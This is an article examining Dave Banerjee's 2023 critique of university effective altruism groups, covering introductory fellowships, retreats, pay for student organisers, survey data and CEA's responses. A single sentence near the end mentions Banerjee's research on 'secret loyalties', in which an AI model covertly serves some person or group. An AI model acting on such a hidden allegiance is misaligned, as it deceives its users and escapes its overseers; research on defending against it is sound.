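# "University EA Groups Need Fixing": Dave Banerjee's 2023 critique of campus effective altruism

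## The post, its author and the groups it describes

Dave Banerjee published the essay *University EA Groups Need Fixing* on the EA Forum on 3 August 2023, while he was a student at Columbia University. He had recently resigned as president of Columbia's effective altruism group. He argued that university groups like it steer their members towards the conclusion that AI safety matters most, while presenting themselves as places for open inquiry.

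Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members compare problems such as global poverty, factory farming, pandemics and the dangers of advanced AI, and ask which deserve the most effort. They call this cause prioritisation. Many favour AI safety, which is work to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Part of the case for this rests on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. On this view, an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) threatens everyone who might live later as well as everyone alive now.

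### What the groups do and who supports them

A university EA group is a student club that introduces students to effective altruism and supports those who want to act on its ideas. Many groups build their year around an introductory fellowship, a discussion course of about eight weeks. A facilitator, often another student, leads a small cohort through set readings. Columbia's version is the Arete Fellowship, which Columbia EA (2025) described to applicants as a discussion-based programme for exploring principles such as cause prioritisation and cost-effectiveness. Students can go on to advanced courses, retreats and conferences, and some become organisers, who run the group.

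University EA groups get much of their money and advice from outside the university. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, was the largest funder of EA groups in 2023 and paid student organisers through a fellowship. The EA Forum's index of posts on *University groups* includes an August 2022 announcement that the EA Infrastructure Fund was ending most of its support for these groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) offers guidance, mentoring and some stipends, runs the main EA conferences and hosts the Forum. CEA (2023) listed a university groups team of three people under Jessica McCurdy. That summer the team launched new rounds of its mentoring programmes and ran a summit and an internship.

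Three people can observe only a few seminars. When CEA introduced its accelerator for new groups, the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff covered about 100 of them. What a first-year student hears about AI risk therefore depends heavily on which older student is facilitating. CEA largely accepted this reliance on students. In a later Forum comment, collected on the page *All of Jessica McCurdy's Comments + Replies*, McCurdy explained that the programmes had concentrated on organisers because the evidence suggested that much of the impact came from them.

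The AI safety field has recruited from campus EA clubs and used them as a model for its own. *AI Safety University Groups*, a guide for students who want to start AI safety clubs, recommended opening with a reading group modelled on the introductory EA programme, which had worked for about 50 EA groups. One commenter under Banerjee's post argued that student recruitment matters more for existential risk than for other causes. Donors who care about malaria can pay people outside the movement to hand out bed nets, the commenter reasoned, but reducing existential risk takes people who understand the problem well enough to work out for themselves what to do, and money alone does not produce them. Another commenter warned that a movement recruiting on this logic could fill up with people focused on existential risk because that cause needed recruits, whether or not it was the right priority.

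### Banerjee's account

Banerjee first heard of Columbia EA as a freshman. There were rumours on campus that the club was a cult, but a friend came back from the fellowship every week with something interesting to report, and Banerjee applied in the spring. He loved it. He had found people who cared about improving the world, at a university whose "sellout culture" he disliked.

When he asked the organisers how to get more involved, they told him about EA Global San Francisco, one of the movement's large conferences, and a retreat for longtermist community builders. He went to both three months after first getting involved. He had about thirty one-to-one conversations at the conference and came away feeling welcome and more ambitious. At the retreat he felt lost, and nodded along as others discussed ideas he had never encountered. He knew he should not change his mind much after any single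 conversation, but almost everyone he spoke to named AI safety as the most important cause, and he went home calling himself a longtermist who prioritised it.

He became president shortly afterwards and served for a year. In the post he admitted two mistakes from that time. When two of the five students in a cohort he facilitated chose AI safety as the most pressing problem, he pushed them towards conferences and advanced programmes and did not follow up with the other three. He also hosted a retreat for newcomers from Columbia, Cornell, NYU and the University of Pennsylvania, partly because he believed that good community builders held retreats. He thought the social side went well. But he felt he had failed because he had not convinced any of the guests to take EA seriously, even though he knew that persuasion was not supposed to be the aim. That admission is better evidence than most of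 his general claims because it concerns his own motives.

His doubts took several months to surface. When he reread older criticisms of EA, he decided he had been too easily convinced. He also noticed that EA circles had rewarded him for professing longtermism and concern about AI, and nobody had asked for his reasons until he stopped. He gave up the presidency and stepped away from the movement, unsure whether he would return. He meant to keep seeing his friends in the group, and planned to spend the next year on his own cause prioritisation and on building general skills.

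From this experience he drew three charges:

- Student groups praise cause prioritisation, but few of their members do it, and many reach AI safety through social pressure or deference, which means adopting a view because trusted people hold it.
- Retreats surround newcomers with confident arguments and give them no time to check any of them.
- Student organisers receive far too much money for running a college club.

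Banerjee hedged these charges more than his title suggests. He admitted that disillusionment had made his tone more aggressive than he intended. He knew Columbia's group first-hand and others only through conversations with organisers at selective US universities, and he did not claim a complete picture. He also granted that AI safety may be the most important problem of our time.

That last concession means that even a conclusive argument for AI safety would not answer Banerjee's criticism, because students can arrive at a true belief by agreeing without thinking it through. One commenter asked whether the dominance of AI in EA is bad at all, if AI is where people can do the most good. Another rightly replied that this missed the complaint, which was about groups that present EA as a question and then steer students heavily towards approved answers.

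### The two critiques he had read

Banerjee named two earlier Forum posts among the criticisms that changed his mind. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022) is by someone who had known about EA for years before university but was put off by the local student group. The post describes organisers who introduced EA from prepared scripts and logged details of private conversations in a contact database without asking. One organiser admitted that if a series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" make those moves.

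Banerjee attributed the problem to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, rather than to bad intentions. The measure was the number of "highly engaged" members. People at the centre of the movement wanted a larger community that also reasoned well, but a second-year student hears only that success means more engaged members by summer. Banerjee illustrated the effect with two invented students. Alice disputes the assumptions in the first session, and is unimpressed when the facilitators thank her and move on without a real answer. Bob, who arrived at university without much direction, finds a purpose and a circle of friends, and has no idea how he would tell if the arguments were wrong. An organiser with a target to meet will spend time on Bob. Bob then recruits others like himself, and over some years the movement loses the people who question its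 arguments. Banerjee added that a survey of EA leaders had ranked five kinds of talent above technical AI expertise, including the ability to work out what matters most, which is roughly Alice's strength.

Banerjee's story is Bob's, told after Bob has had second thoughts.

*Doing EA Better* (2023) criticises how the whole movement forms its beliefs. About ten anonymous contributors, most of whom worked on existential risk, wrote more than 20,000 words, and several of their points apply to student groups. They argued that "value-aligned", a common term of approval in EA, in practice meant accepting a package of views that included longtermism, and that university recruitment aimed at a narrow type of student. They also argued that people who depend on a few closely connected funders have good reason to keep fundamental doubts to themselves. This applies to paid student organisers who hope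 for a career in the movement.

Both posts rest on personal experience and reasoning about incentives, and *Bad Omens* calls part of its reasoning about incentives speculative. Banerjee had read both before he wrote his own post, so his agreement with them is not independent confirmation. He added a signed, first-hand account of running a group. At least one commenter thought that his name and his resignation made the post vastly more valuable than an anonymous version would have been.

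### Is Columbia typical?

The post drew a large audience, with more than 100 comments and 362 karma by February 2024. Karma is the Forum's tally of votes, in which some users' votes count for more than others'. *Bad Omens* had 568 karma from 346 votes at about the same time. Readers may also vote for a post because they find it useful, even if they haven't had a similar experience.

Some readers of *University EA Groups Need Fixing* described similar experiences. One commenter reported an "almost identical experience" at another university. The student had helped restart the local club but left because the other members would not engage with criticism of AI safety. The commenter wrote that almost every regular member focused on AI, and that those who did found it easier to win recognition from senior people and funding from EA organisations. A philosophy group that the commenter ran with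 a partner eventually stopped meeting. Another reader found the post's description of retreats disconcertingly close to their own experience, and had felt alone in it until then.

Others reported different experiences. An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada had observed none of the problems, asked which groups Banerjee had spoken to, and suggested that "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" would be a more accurate title. Muchiri described a facilitator who met members one to one, asked whether EA was helping them think better, and encouraged them to name causes the movement neglected. Another reader had attended Arete seminars at Ivy League universities and seen what looked like fairly sophisticated evaluation of the arguments.

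The Waterloo organiser was right about the title but less so about the post itself. By the organiser's description, the Waterloo group was small, ran no introductory fellowship, paid nobody and did not try to turn students into EAs. It helped members with projects such as a cheap air purifier and a donations advice site. A group that has dropped most of the practices Banerjee criticised cannot show that those practices are harmless. If anything, the fact that it was doing well fits his argument. The account from the reader at the Ivy League seminars is a bigger problem for him, because that reader had seen the same kind of course at the same kind of university.

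McCurdy had seen many applications, which gave her a wider view than any single student. In a reply to Banerjee, she wrote that he was "certainly not alone" and that the most common reason her team declined to support a group was that its organisers agreed with EA ideas without understanding the important arguments around them. She gave no figures and was describing only groups that CEA had turned away, but she had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem.

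The comments show that Banerjee's experience was not unique to Columbia. They cannot be used to estimate how common it is, because the commenters were self-selected, which could bias an estimate in either direction. Students with a grievance have more reason to comment than those who enjoyed eight weeks of discussing charity and moved on. But students who disliked a group and left may never read the EA Forum, and *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* warns that people who walk out of an introductory talk seldom give their reasons.

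In the comments on that earlier post, an organiser in Cambridge reported overhearing about ten groups of three people at a freshers' fair agreeing that EA was a cult. Between 2,000 and 3,000 people had walked past, so these sceptics were only 1 or 2 per cent. Another commenter called even this evidence anecdotal, and doubted that the movement should change course over it. Measuring the problem Banerjee describes would require a survey of everyone who started a fellowship at a fair sample of groups, including those who dropped out. The sample would also have to include more than the selective universities he knew, as a further commenter implied by asking how many groups exist at community colleges and historically black colleges.

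### What Banerjee did next

Banerjee graduated in December 2024 with a computer science degree, according to his Forum profile, and he now works on AI. He has been a security engineer at a hedge fund, a research assistant in hardware security and a summer fellow at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. He then joined the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that lists him on its compute policy team, which deals with the computing power behind AI. According to his biography at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, his main concern is extreme concentrations of power, and his work includes "secret loyalties", where an AI model secretly serves some person or group. In *AI Integrity*, he discusses defending government AI systems against this kind of hidden tampering.

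The public record does not show that this career was a retraction, or that the pipeline worked on him after all. He never denied that AI might be the most important problem, and he left Columbia EA intending to think his priorities through. His public biographies do not explain how he got from that plan to his present job, and none of the four comments on his Forum profile mentions the 2023 post. In the most closely related comment, he answered a poll on whether people can rationally choose between causes without engaging deeply with philosophy. He disagreed, at 90 per cent, and pointed to population ethics and wild animal ethics as questions that could change the answer.

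## The introductory fellowship and the convergence on AI safety

Every highly engaged EA Banerjee knew had settled on AI safety as the most pressing problem, whether or not they had a background in AI, except those who had arrived already committed to animal welfare or with a strong background in biology. He suspected that some of these exceptions had not compared causes carefully either. He described the groups he knew best as factories for people who care about existential risk, and in his account the process began with the introductory fellowship.

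### The caricature and the syllabus

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee retold the eight weeks of the Arete Fellowship as a series of exclamations. He wrote that he was obviously exaggerating, but he thought the account was close to life, especially when a new and excited organiser ran the course. Many groups follow a syllabus that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) publishes. Its sessions and readings appear in CEA's *Introduction to Effective Altruism*. CEA staff revised the syllabus in the summer of 2022 and explained in *Give us feedback on the new version of the Effective Altruism Handbook* (2022) that they had shifted the emphasis towards general concepts and thinking tools. 80,000 Hours, which Banerjee mentions in his version, is an organisation that gives career advice to people in the movement and ranks the world's problems.

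| Week | Banerjee's version | CEA's syllabus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You can change the world with your time and money | Trade-offs, and seeking the truth instead of defending one's own ideas |
| 2 | Some charities are far better than others | Global health and poverty; students estimate what a tenth of their lifetime income could achieve |
| 3 | Empathy is nice, so try it on animals | Moral concern for animals; students write to an imagined friend from the past who tolerates slavery or some other wrong |
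| 4 | The world might end, and this matters more than weeks 1 to 3 | Existential risk, with engineered pandemics as the main example |
| 5 | Care about future people, and if that sounds weird, take ideas more seriously | The case for and against longtermism; forecasting |
| 6 | AI will kill us all, and 80,000 Hours wants you to work on it | Reasons to worry about AI, and ways to reduce the risk |
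| 7 | Tell us what you think, and the facilitator will lecture you if you disagree | Criticisms of EA, and forming one's own view |
| 8 | Go to a conference, a retreat, the Bay Area | Applying the ideas to one's own life and career |

Banerjee got the topics and their order right. His line about taking ideas seriously also has a basis, since CEA puts that phrase at the top of its advice to participants. But CEA uses the phrase more carefully, to mean that students should ask how they could tell whether an idea is true and what evidence would convince them they were wrong.

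The caricature is least accurate for weeks 5 and 7. In week 5, the required reading includes an essay by someone who is "probably not a longtermist". In week 7, students read a critique of effective altruism, write down their own objections, and make the strongest case they can against an idea from the course that they have come to accept. That week's optional reading includes *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, one of the two posts that later changed Banerjee's mind.

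Week 6 is more one-sided. All the required readings on AI explain why it might be dangerous or what people can do about it, including a review of careers in AI safety research. CEA made the sceptics of AI risk optional reading, but it did the same with critics of its animal welfare material, so it wasn't giving AI special protection. Still, a student who did only the required reading would encounter a critic of longtermism in week 5 but no sceptic of AI risk until week 7 at the earliest. This gap matters because AI safety was the cause students were converging on.

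One new organiser thought introductory fellowships spent too much time on longtermism. They had come to EA from vegan advocacy through a six-week fellowship with only one week on the subject, and after a lot of reading they now believed that this is the most important century in history. Three weeks of longtermism at the start might have scared them off, so they suggested a six-week course with an optional two-week extension. Another organiser disagreed, partly because they thought leaving out AI would be dishonest. Newcomers who later saw all the AI jobs on the 80,000 Hours website would wonder why nobody had mentioned the subject. That organiser's group had kept the AI week but made its career readings optional. The second organiser's argument is stronger, because Banerjee's complaint is that groups steer students without admitting it, and a course that left out what the movement's core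 members work on would make that worse.

### How a group might come to agree

Banerjee offered several explanations for the convergence and ran them together. They need separating, because each would call for a different remedy.

The simplest explanation for the convergence is persuasion. A facilitator who is passionate about AI talks students round, and answers their doubts in week 7 with a few minutes' lecture in defence of EA. One commenter objected that this isn't supposed to happen, since the guidance tells facilitators to guide the discussion, not to win it. But that guidance shows what CEA wants, and is only weak evidence of how student facilitators behave. Banerjee himself raised a more serious doubt. He wrote in a short list of caveats that he probably overestimated how much facilitators influence people, and that those who become highly engaged mostly had worldviews close to EA's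 already. If he is right, the fellowship selects sympathetic students more than it changes students' minds.

Social reward works without anyone having to make an argument. Banerjee had won approval for saying he was concerned about AI, and people asked for his reasons only when he stopped. A commenter recalled a fairly new member of a university group who said they "should" believe that longtermism or AI safety was the top cause. When asked what they actually prioritised, the student said mental health.

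Others remembered the opposite. One reader had felt that senior EAs did not take them seriously when they agreed for sloppy reasons, and another had seen this from both sides of such conversations. A third had often faced hard questions about AI risk from senior people in the San Francisco Bay Area, and thought that mainly group leaders and fellow students rewarded poor reasoning. If so, the accounts would be compatible, and the problem would be among undergraduates, as Banerjee said. The uneven burden of proof does not require bad faith. One commenter admitted to noticing bad arguments more readily when they disagreed with the conclusions.

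Banerjee accepted that everyone has to defer to others on much of cause prioritisation. It bothered him that few people in EA would admit to taking their priorities from 80,000 Hours, because working out how to do the most good is supposed to be the point of the movement. CEA does teach a way to handle this. *Independent impressions*, a required reading for week 7, distinguishes between what you would believe based on the arguments alone and what you believe once you also take into account that other people disagree. A student who keeps the two apart can defer openly, and could respectably say in week 8, "I haven't worked this out, but people I trust think it's AI."

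Students may also be deferring to a consensus that is weaker than it looks. Two commenters reported that people at core EA organisations disagreed about AI risk far more than the movement's general atmosphere suggested. One of them proposed ending each fellowship by showing students survey data on what EAs prioritise.

### What selection can do by itself

Banerjee's last explanation is that students who reject longtermism leave. Those who liked the weeks on charities and animals but not the weeks on extinction may conclude, mistakenly in his view, that EA has no place for them. The students who stay run the group the following year.

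A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 20 students finish a fellowship and 8 of them favour AI safety. Of those 8, 60 per cent stay in the group, while only 20 per cent of the other 12 do. On average, that leaves 4.8 students who favour AI safety and 2.4 who don't. The share who favour it has risen from 40 per cent to two thirds, even though nobody has changed their mind. If the remaining students take an advanced course with the same drop-out rates, the share rises to six in seven. Each round triples the ratio of students who favour AI safety to those who don't, because the first group is three times as likely to stay.

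The process can do harm even though nobody in this example has been manipulated. The rates at which people stay depend partly on how the organisers treat them, as Banerjee's own cohort shows. By the final week, two of his five students named AI safety as the most pressing problem, two named global health and one named climate change. The two who chose AI safety had no background in AI, and he later thought he should have told them their conclusion was shaky and helped them reason better. Instead he steered them towards conferences and advanced courses, and left the other three alone.

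This is nearly worthless as evidence of persuasion, because Banerjee does not report what the five believed in week 1, and most of them finished the course favouring causes already familiar to any newspaper reader. It is much better evidence of selection, because an organiser used the students' answers to decide which of them to invite further in.

### What the surveys can show

Rethink Priorities surveys people in the effective altruism movement about their priorities. The latest published results on this question are in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025), which analysed about 1,850 responses. Respondents who considered themselves highly engaged would give 38.9 per cent of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to causes that help people in the near term. Less engaged respondents would give 29.7 and 45.8 per cent. Rethink Priorities'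 summary of the results, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, reports that engagement is by far the strongest predictor of someone's priorities.

Banerjee was right that priorities shift as engagement rises, but the shift he described was more extreme than the one the survey found in the movement as a whole. Highly engaged respondents rated both AI and animal welfare more highly than less engaged respondents did, and they still wanted to spend most of the money on causes other than longtermist ones. Being a student made only a marginal difference once Pedersen and Moss had controlled for engagement. Banerjee's acquaintances at selective universities may have been unusual.

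The contrast is starker in the 2022 wave. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, reported that 47 per cent of highly engaged respondents gave their top rating only to a longtermist cause and 13 per cent only to a near-term one. Among the less engaged, the figures were 26 and 31 per cent. Either selection or persuasion alone could produce this gap. If selection alone did, and both groups started with the same mix of views as the less engaged, longtermists would have to be a little over four times as likely as those who favoured near-term causes to become highly engaged. That is somewhat more than the threefold difference in the invented example.

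Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, which covers an older wave, found that 42 per cent of respondents had switched causes since joining the movement. Of those who switched, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty and 54 per cent had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. Nearly a quarter of all respondents had therefore moved in the direction Banerjee describes, so selection cannot fully explain the convergence. But the data do not distinguish people who switched after a year of careful reading from people who switched after a weekend of flattery, and they mostly exclude people who left the movement. Rethink Charity also warned against inferring too strong a link between involvement and priorities.

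Each of these surveys covers only the people who chose to answer, at a single point in time. The 2024 analysis accounted for age, gender, ethnicity, student status and year of joining, but not for whether people had come in through a university fellowship. To separate persuasion from selection, someone would have to ask the same students for their priorities before week 1, after week 8 and again a year later, including those who had left. Banerjee could easily have collected the before-and-after answers on paper in two sessions.

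### Objections to the argument

Several commenters disputed the evidence from the cohort of five. One correctly said that two in five was not very strong evidence of groupthink. Another challenged the idea that something has "likely" gone wrong when a student without an AI background prioritises AI, asking whether anyone needs a background in climate science to prioritise climate change, or in development economics to prioritise poverty. Banerjee had tried to anticipate this objection by saying that the same doubt applied to any cause outside the mainstream, since mainstream causes have a higher prior probability of being important. The commenter replied that this was just deference to wider society, and that the process by which causes become mainstream isn't very reliable.

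Banerjee has the weaker argument in this exchange. He can't consistently object to students borrowing their priorities from 80,000 Hours while accepting those who borrow theirs from the news. The commenter who dismissed the two in five proposed a better test, which was whether students can explain their reasons in their own words or only repeat phrases they have heard. That test applies equally to the student who said climate change, and Banerjee does not seem to have used it with any of the five.

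A different objection was that Banerjee expected too much. One commenter argued that undergraduates new to the subject can't do original work on it. They should read and judge the existing arguments, as the fellowship has them do, and it's no surprise if most end up at the most popular position. Others replied that judging arguments is different from deferring, and that Banerjee was complaining about deference. The first commenter agreed but pointed out that the two can look quite similar from outside. This is a fair warning about all the evidence here, including Banerjee's, because an observer who sees that a group agrees about AI learns very little about how its members reached that view.

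It also partly weakens the objection that AI's prominence is justified if the case for it is strong. The commenter who answered that objection pointed out that the charge concerns steering students while claiming neutrality, and saw no conflict between the two positions. In the commenter's view, funders could pay for campus groups devoted to existential risk if those groups did not advertise themselves as covering all of EA. Someone who works with both kinds of group described two imaginary communities doing almost identical work. In one, everyone treats the importance of AI safety as self-evident. In the other, a large share of members have tentatively reached the same view, know which assumptions it rests on, and can discuss the group's social pressures openly.

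In the only reply to defend the pressure itself, a commenter argued that many people need a push to go from living normally to acting on unusual ideas, and are often grateful for it afterwards. The commenter added that others hold the ideas for poor reasons, and keep them because of their friends, but may still do good work. The commenter did not straightforwardly endorse this, but doubted that healthy reasoning should always take priority when it reduces impact. Banerjee had already said he would rather have a smaller group that reasons well than one that produces more excellent AI safety researchers. This disagreement is about values, so a survey of fellowship students will not settle it. However, a group that accepted worse reasoning for the sake of impact could hardly keep telling first-years that it only wants them to think for themselves.

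### CEA's reply and the syllabus since 2023

McCurdy replied that her university groups team was also quite worried about epistemic norms, meaning a group's habits in forming beliefs. The team had published advice on them, and it screened organisers for whether they understood the arguments for their claims and the common counterarguments. Interviewers put several counterarguments to each applicant. The team told applicants who fell short to do some reading, and let them apply again later. McCurdy conceded that some who fell short were accepted by mistake, and that her team knowingly accepted others who were aware of the gaps in their understanding, because students are supposed to be learning.

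This filter is sensible and addresses the right problem, but it applies only to organisers who want CEA's support. Also, the person leading the week 6 discussion may be another student whom CEA has never met.

A member of CEA's Virtual Programs team, which runs the fellowship online, was considering changes to the curriculum and promised to look at readers' suggestions, including the survey data and something on groupthink. But they guessed that much of the trouble came from personal dynamics rather than the readings and would need other solutions. A facilitator in Cyprus offered some support for this. The facilitator had decided against starting a local group, partly for fear that it would settle on one cause, and taught the online version instead. They wrote that participants defended their own views easily because there was no hierarchy or community to impress. Some participants went on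 to AI safety, others to climate change, biological risks or founding charities. This is one facilitator's impression, and people who sign up online may differ from those who join a campus club, but it is the closest the discussion comes to comparing the same syllabus in a different social setting.

CEA still revised the syllabus. Less than four weeks after Banerjee's post, MvK, McCurdy and McGurk (2023) invited suggestions for a new edition in *Request for public input*. They cited participants' feedback and the surge of public attention to AI among their reasons, and said they had no plans to fundamentally change how the course represented different causes.

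The resulting changes, which a colleague announced in April 2024, were mostly small. CEA moved some general material on comparing problems from the existential risk session to week 2, added a page on global health, and added the paper *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* to the AI session. In week 7, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, it replaced some older criticisms of free spending with readings on naive consequentialism, roughly the habit of letting good ends excuse bad means. The colleague explained that people were fairly happy with the content and that some of the feedback conflicted, but acknowledged that another editor might have changed more. The review drew on interviews, an open survey, reading times and participants' comments, but its listed steps did not include checking whether the course changed anyone's priorities.

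A year later, CEA's groups team published *We're revamping the intro fellowship* (2025), an April Fools' post that proposed replacing the fellowship with a six-month group hike with no readings. The team began the post by saying that the syllabus was about three years old and that many organisers wanted an update.

In May 2026 the real course, *The Introduction to Effective Altruism Handbook*, still had eight chapters in the order that Banerjee mocked. The chapters on existential risk, longtermism and AI took up 212 of the 655 minutes of reading, or about a third. *6. Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)* still began with readings that made the case for worrying, which now included the new paper. In *7. What do you think?*, CEA still referred students to some of the strongest counterarguments and to a list of less common causes.

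The bigger change came from outside the syllabus, when 80,000 Hours narrowed its career advising towards AI. Organisers who send students there are therefore no longer sending them to a neutral adviser. CEA told organisers to keep the 80,000 Hours articles in their fellowships, but said those who had been recommending the whole website could consider pointing students to particular pages instead.

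## Retreats and payments to student organisers

Students who wanted to get more involved after finishing a fellowship often went to a retreat, a few days away with other members. Banerjee noted that people in the movement considered retreats one of the best ways to build a university group. An April 2022 Forum post, *University Groups Should Do More Retreats*, recommended them and now links to Banerjee's post. He objected to how retreats work, though he did not dispute that they do. He thought they "disable people's epistemic immune system", so that guests accept claims they would normally question.

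### How a retreat might change someone's mind

*University EA Groups Need Fixing* argues that retreats leave newcomers unusually confident in what they hear there. In its account, newcomers feel uncomfortable in an unfamiliar place and don't want to draw attention to themselves, so they avoid disagreeing with organisers or speakers, and some smooth over their doubts in order to belong. Meanwhile, people they have just met make confident claims about subjects the newcomers know little about. To answer, they would have to read the arguments and counterarguments, but people don't go to retreats to read alone in a bedroom, so for five days they can do little except trust the other guests.

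That raised confidence is the most important part of the argument because it explains why thinking things over at home may not be enough. Banerjee expected people to start from a belief that the retreat had already inflated, and to find it hard to become less confident again.

He supported this with a warning from the blogger Scott Alexander about "taking ideas seriously", the habit of noticing when a new idea should have major consequences. Alexander thought this was the wrong strategy "for 99% of people, 99% of the time", and that people should learn it last, after the skills for judging which ideas are correct. He suggested that the people who do it best are very clever, perhaps because anyone else who tried it would soon have fallen for a lot of terrible arguments. CEA's fellowship advice combines the habit with checking the evidence, a step that a retreat with no time for reading leaves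 out.

Banerjee's own San Francisco retreat had another problem, which he did not spell out. It was for longtermist community builders, so most guests would probably have named AI safety as the most important cause whether or not it is. Hearing this from a tenth guest should have added very little evidence beyond hearing it from the first, but it is hard to discount people's views that way when they are friendly, clever and talking to you in person.

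Banerjee felt that he had convinced none of the newcomers at the retreat he hosted himself, which is a problem for his theory. If an unfamiliar place and a full schedule were enough to persuade people, some of them should have been convinced. However, all his guests were new, so they had no group of confident insiders to defer to. One retreat can't settle the matter, but the comparison suggests that the presence of such a group matters more than the setting.

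Banerjee also had smaller complaints. He said retreats can alienate someone who knows nobody when everyone else seems to be friends already, and that guests feel pressure to appear "in the know". He thought it was a bad sign if people feared losing a friendship once they stopped looking impactful. He also suspected that moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many people in the movement work on AI, has much the same effect as a retreat.

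McCurdy apologised, since Banerjee had attended one of her team's summits. She called retreats "high-variance interventions" and thought her team could do more to make them humble and welcoming, but she rejected the idea that they work mainly by switching off people's defences. She argued that retreats give people time to think about big ideas, which they rarely set aside in ordinary life, and let them meet others who have acted on those ideas, which makes doing so seem possible. Her own first few retreats were intense and she often felt she didn't belong, but she looked back on them as hugely valuable. It helped that she could return to a community that would challenge what she had heard.

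Her defence does not fully answer the charge, because time to talk about big ideas is different from time to check them. Her point about having another community is stronger, since friends who disagree can temper an exaggerated belief. Another community would have been less help to Banerjee, who became president of the EA group soon after coming home from San Francisco.

The most useful comment on retreats came from someone who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, whose workshops on reasoning deliberately used an intense atmosphere to make people receptive to new ways of thinking. The commenter had always thought this risky, but was impressed that the staff used it only to teach methods. Many of the staff were extremely worried about existential risk, yet the commenter never heard them discuss applying the techniques to AI safety. The commenter became significantly less willing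 to support the university programme in its current form after learning that student retreats used a similar atmosphere to promote a particular cause.

This commenter, who had seen others use the mechanism on purpose, supports Banerjee's account of it and offers organisers a rule they could follow. Another commenter proposed a similar rule, that facilitators should behave like philosophy lecturers, who want students to understand the arguments on both sides more than they want agreement. Neither suggestion gives guests time to read, as a free morning and a reading list would.

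### What the retreat ratings measure

In August 2024, CEA held a retreat for organisers from a small set of universities in its pilot programme, including Columbia, to plan their semester. *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* (CEA Groups Team, Joris and colleagues, 2024) reported that attendees rated their likelihood of recommending the retreat at 9.6 out of 10, and that their motivation to build their groups rose from 7.2 to 8.4. A companion post by CEA gave the recommendation score as 9.5.

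These good scores do not test Banerjee's claim, because he would expect a retreat that disables people's judgement to motivate them as well. His own San Francisco retreat would probably have scored well on motivation, even though he later decided he had been too easily convinced there. In addition, the guests in August 2024 already ran groups, whereas Banerjee was worried about newcomers.

CEA said in its September 2023 review that these likelihood-to-recommend ratings were not the best measure of value, though they were useful for comparing programmes over time. Its London summit that May had scored relatively low, but the team still thought it had led to worthwhile cooperation between groups.

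A proper test would ask guests beforehand how confident they were in several claims and what they thought was the best argument against each. The organisers would repeat the questions on the last day and three months later, and also put them to applicants who had lost a lottery for places. If the guests became more confident but no better at stating the counterarguments, Banerjee would have a strong case. CEA's published results include no such test.

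Later in 2024, CEA dropped its summer internship and the organiser retreat it usually held over the northern winter break. It still considered both relatively valuable, but the team had fewer than three full-time staff and wanted to concentrate on mentoring, recruitment and grants. CEA left open the possibility of a summer retreat. None of its reasons concerned pressure on guests, so the decision was not a concession to Banerjee.

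In 2026, CEA lists a retreat only as something organisers in its mentoring scheme, the *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*, will "potentially" get. Student groups can still apply for money to hold their own through CEA's *Group Support Grants*, with a limit of $150 a person for two nights and one retreat per semester. CEA is more reluctant to fund retreats than ordinary expenses because retreats cost more and are harder to organise. Two nights is much shorter than the five days Banerjee described, though CEA does not present the limit as a safeguard.

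Elsewhere the format is growing. In 2026 Kairos, a nonprofit that brings people into AI safety, took over the Global Challenges Project workshops, to which Banerjee had once steered his students. Kairos considers short in-person workshops among the most effective ways to recruit, especially for moving people who already know about AI safety into full-time work. It expected to run six workshops between June and November, each with about 30 people. Banerjee worried about such events because he also thought they were effective. People who attend an AI safety workshop at least know what they signed up for, but they may have no more time to check what they hear than people at other retreats do.

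### What organisers earned

Banerjee wrote that he had received "an outrageous amount of money" to lead Columbia's group, and that he would not apply for such funding again. He did not give the amount. A commenter quoted the rates for Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship, which ranged from $45,000 to $80,000 a year for US undergraduates working full-time. Part-time organisers received a proportionate share. Most organisers worked 15 hours a week or less.

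The quoted rates do not show how Open Philanthropy calculated the share. Another commenter pointed out that US employers commonly treat 2,000 hours as a full-time year, which would make the range $22.50 to $40 an hour. A student who organised for 15 hours a week over 30 weeks would work 450 hours. The table compares what that student would earn at different rates, including the lower range that a commenter on Open Philanthropy's December 2024 announcement quoted from its website.

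| Rate | Per hour | For 450 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Student jobs at Haverford College, as a commenter recalled | $9–10 | $4,050–4,500 |
| Banerjee's suggested rate | $15 | $6,750 |
| Open Philanthropy in 2023, assuming a 2,000-hour year | $22.50–40 | $10,125–18,000 |
| Open Philanthropy in December 2024 | $21–27 | $9,450–12,150 |

Banerjee wanted to make the fellowship need-based. Failing that, he thought Open Philanthropy should cut the rate to about $15 an hour if its exit survey of organisers showed that pay was somewhat helpful, though he admitted he was "just throwing" that number out. If the survey showed little or no effect, he thought it should stop paying. He doubted that pay made much difference, because most organisers he knew of came from wealthy families and being paid had not made him take the role more seriously. He was also sure that the campus newspaper would attack the group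 if it found out about the payments.

Banerjee's claim that all other college students volunteer to run their clubs was too strong. One organiser knew of environmental and Christian groups on their campus that paid students or interns, and the Haverford commenter remembered one paid committee. But Open Philanthropy later found that paying undergraduates for part-time organising was fairly unusual in other fields. A British reader wrote that, as a new student, they would have thought much less of an EA stall if they had learned that the people running it were paid.

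### What pay does to a club

A former Columbia student who now donates to charity argued that the further a club's pay rises above the going rate for campus jobs, the more it attracts people who want the money and don't care about the mission. Companies have the same problem, the commenter said, but they can assess and dismiss staff, which student clubs mostly can't do. Another commenter replied that an outside funder, not Columbia EA, paid the club's leaders. They applied to the funder individually, it interviewed them, and nobody advertised the positions on a jobs board.

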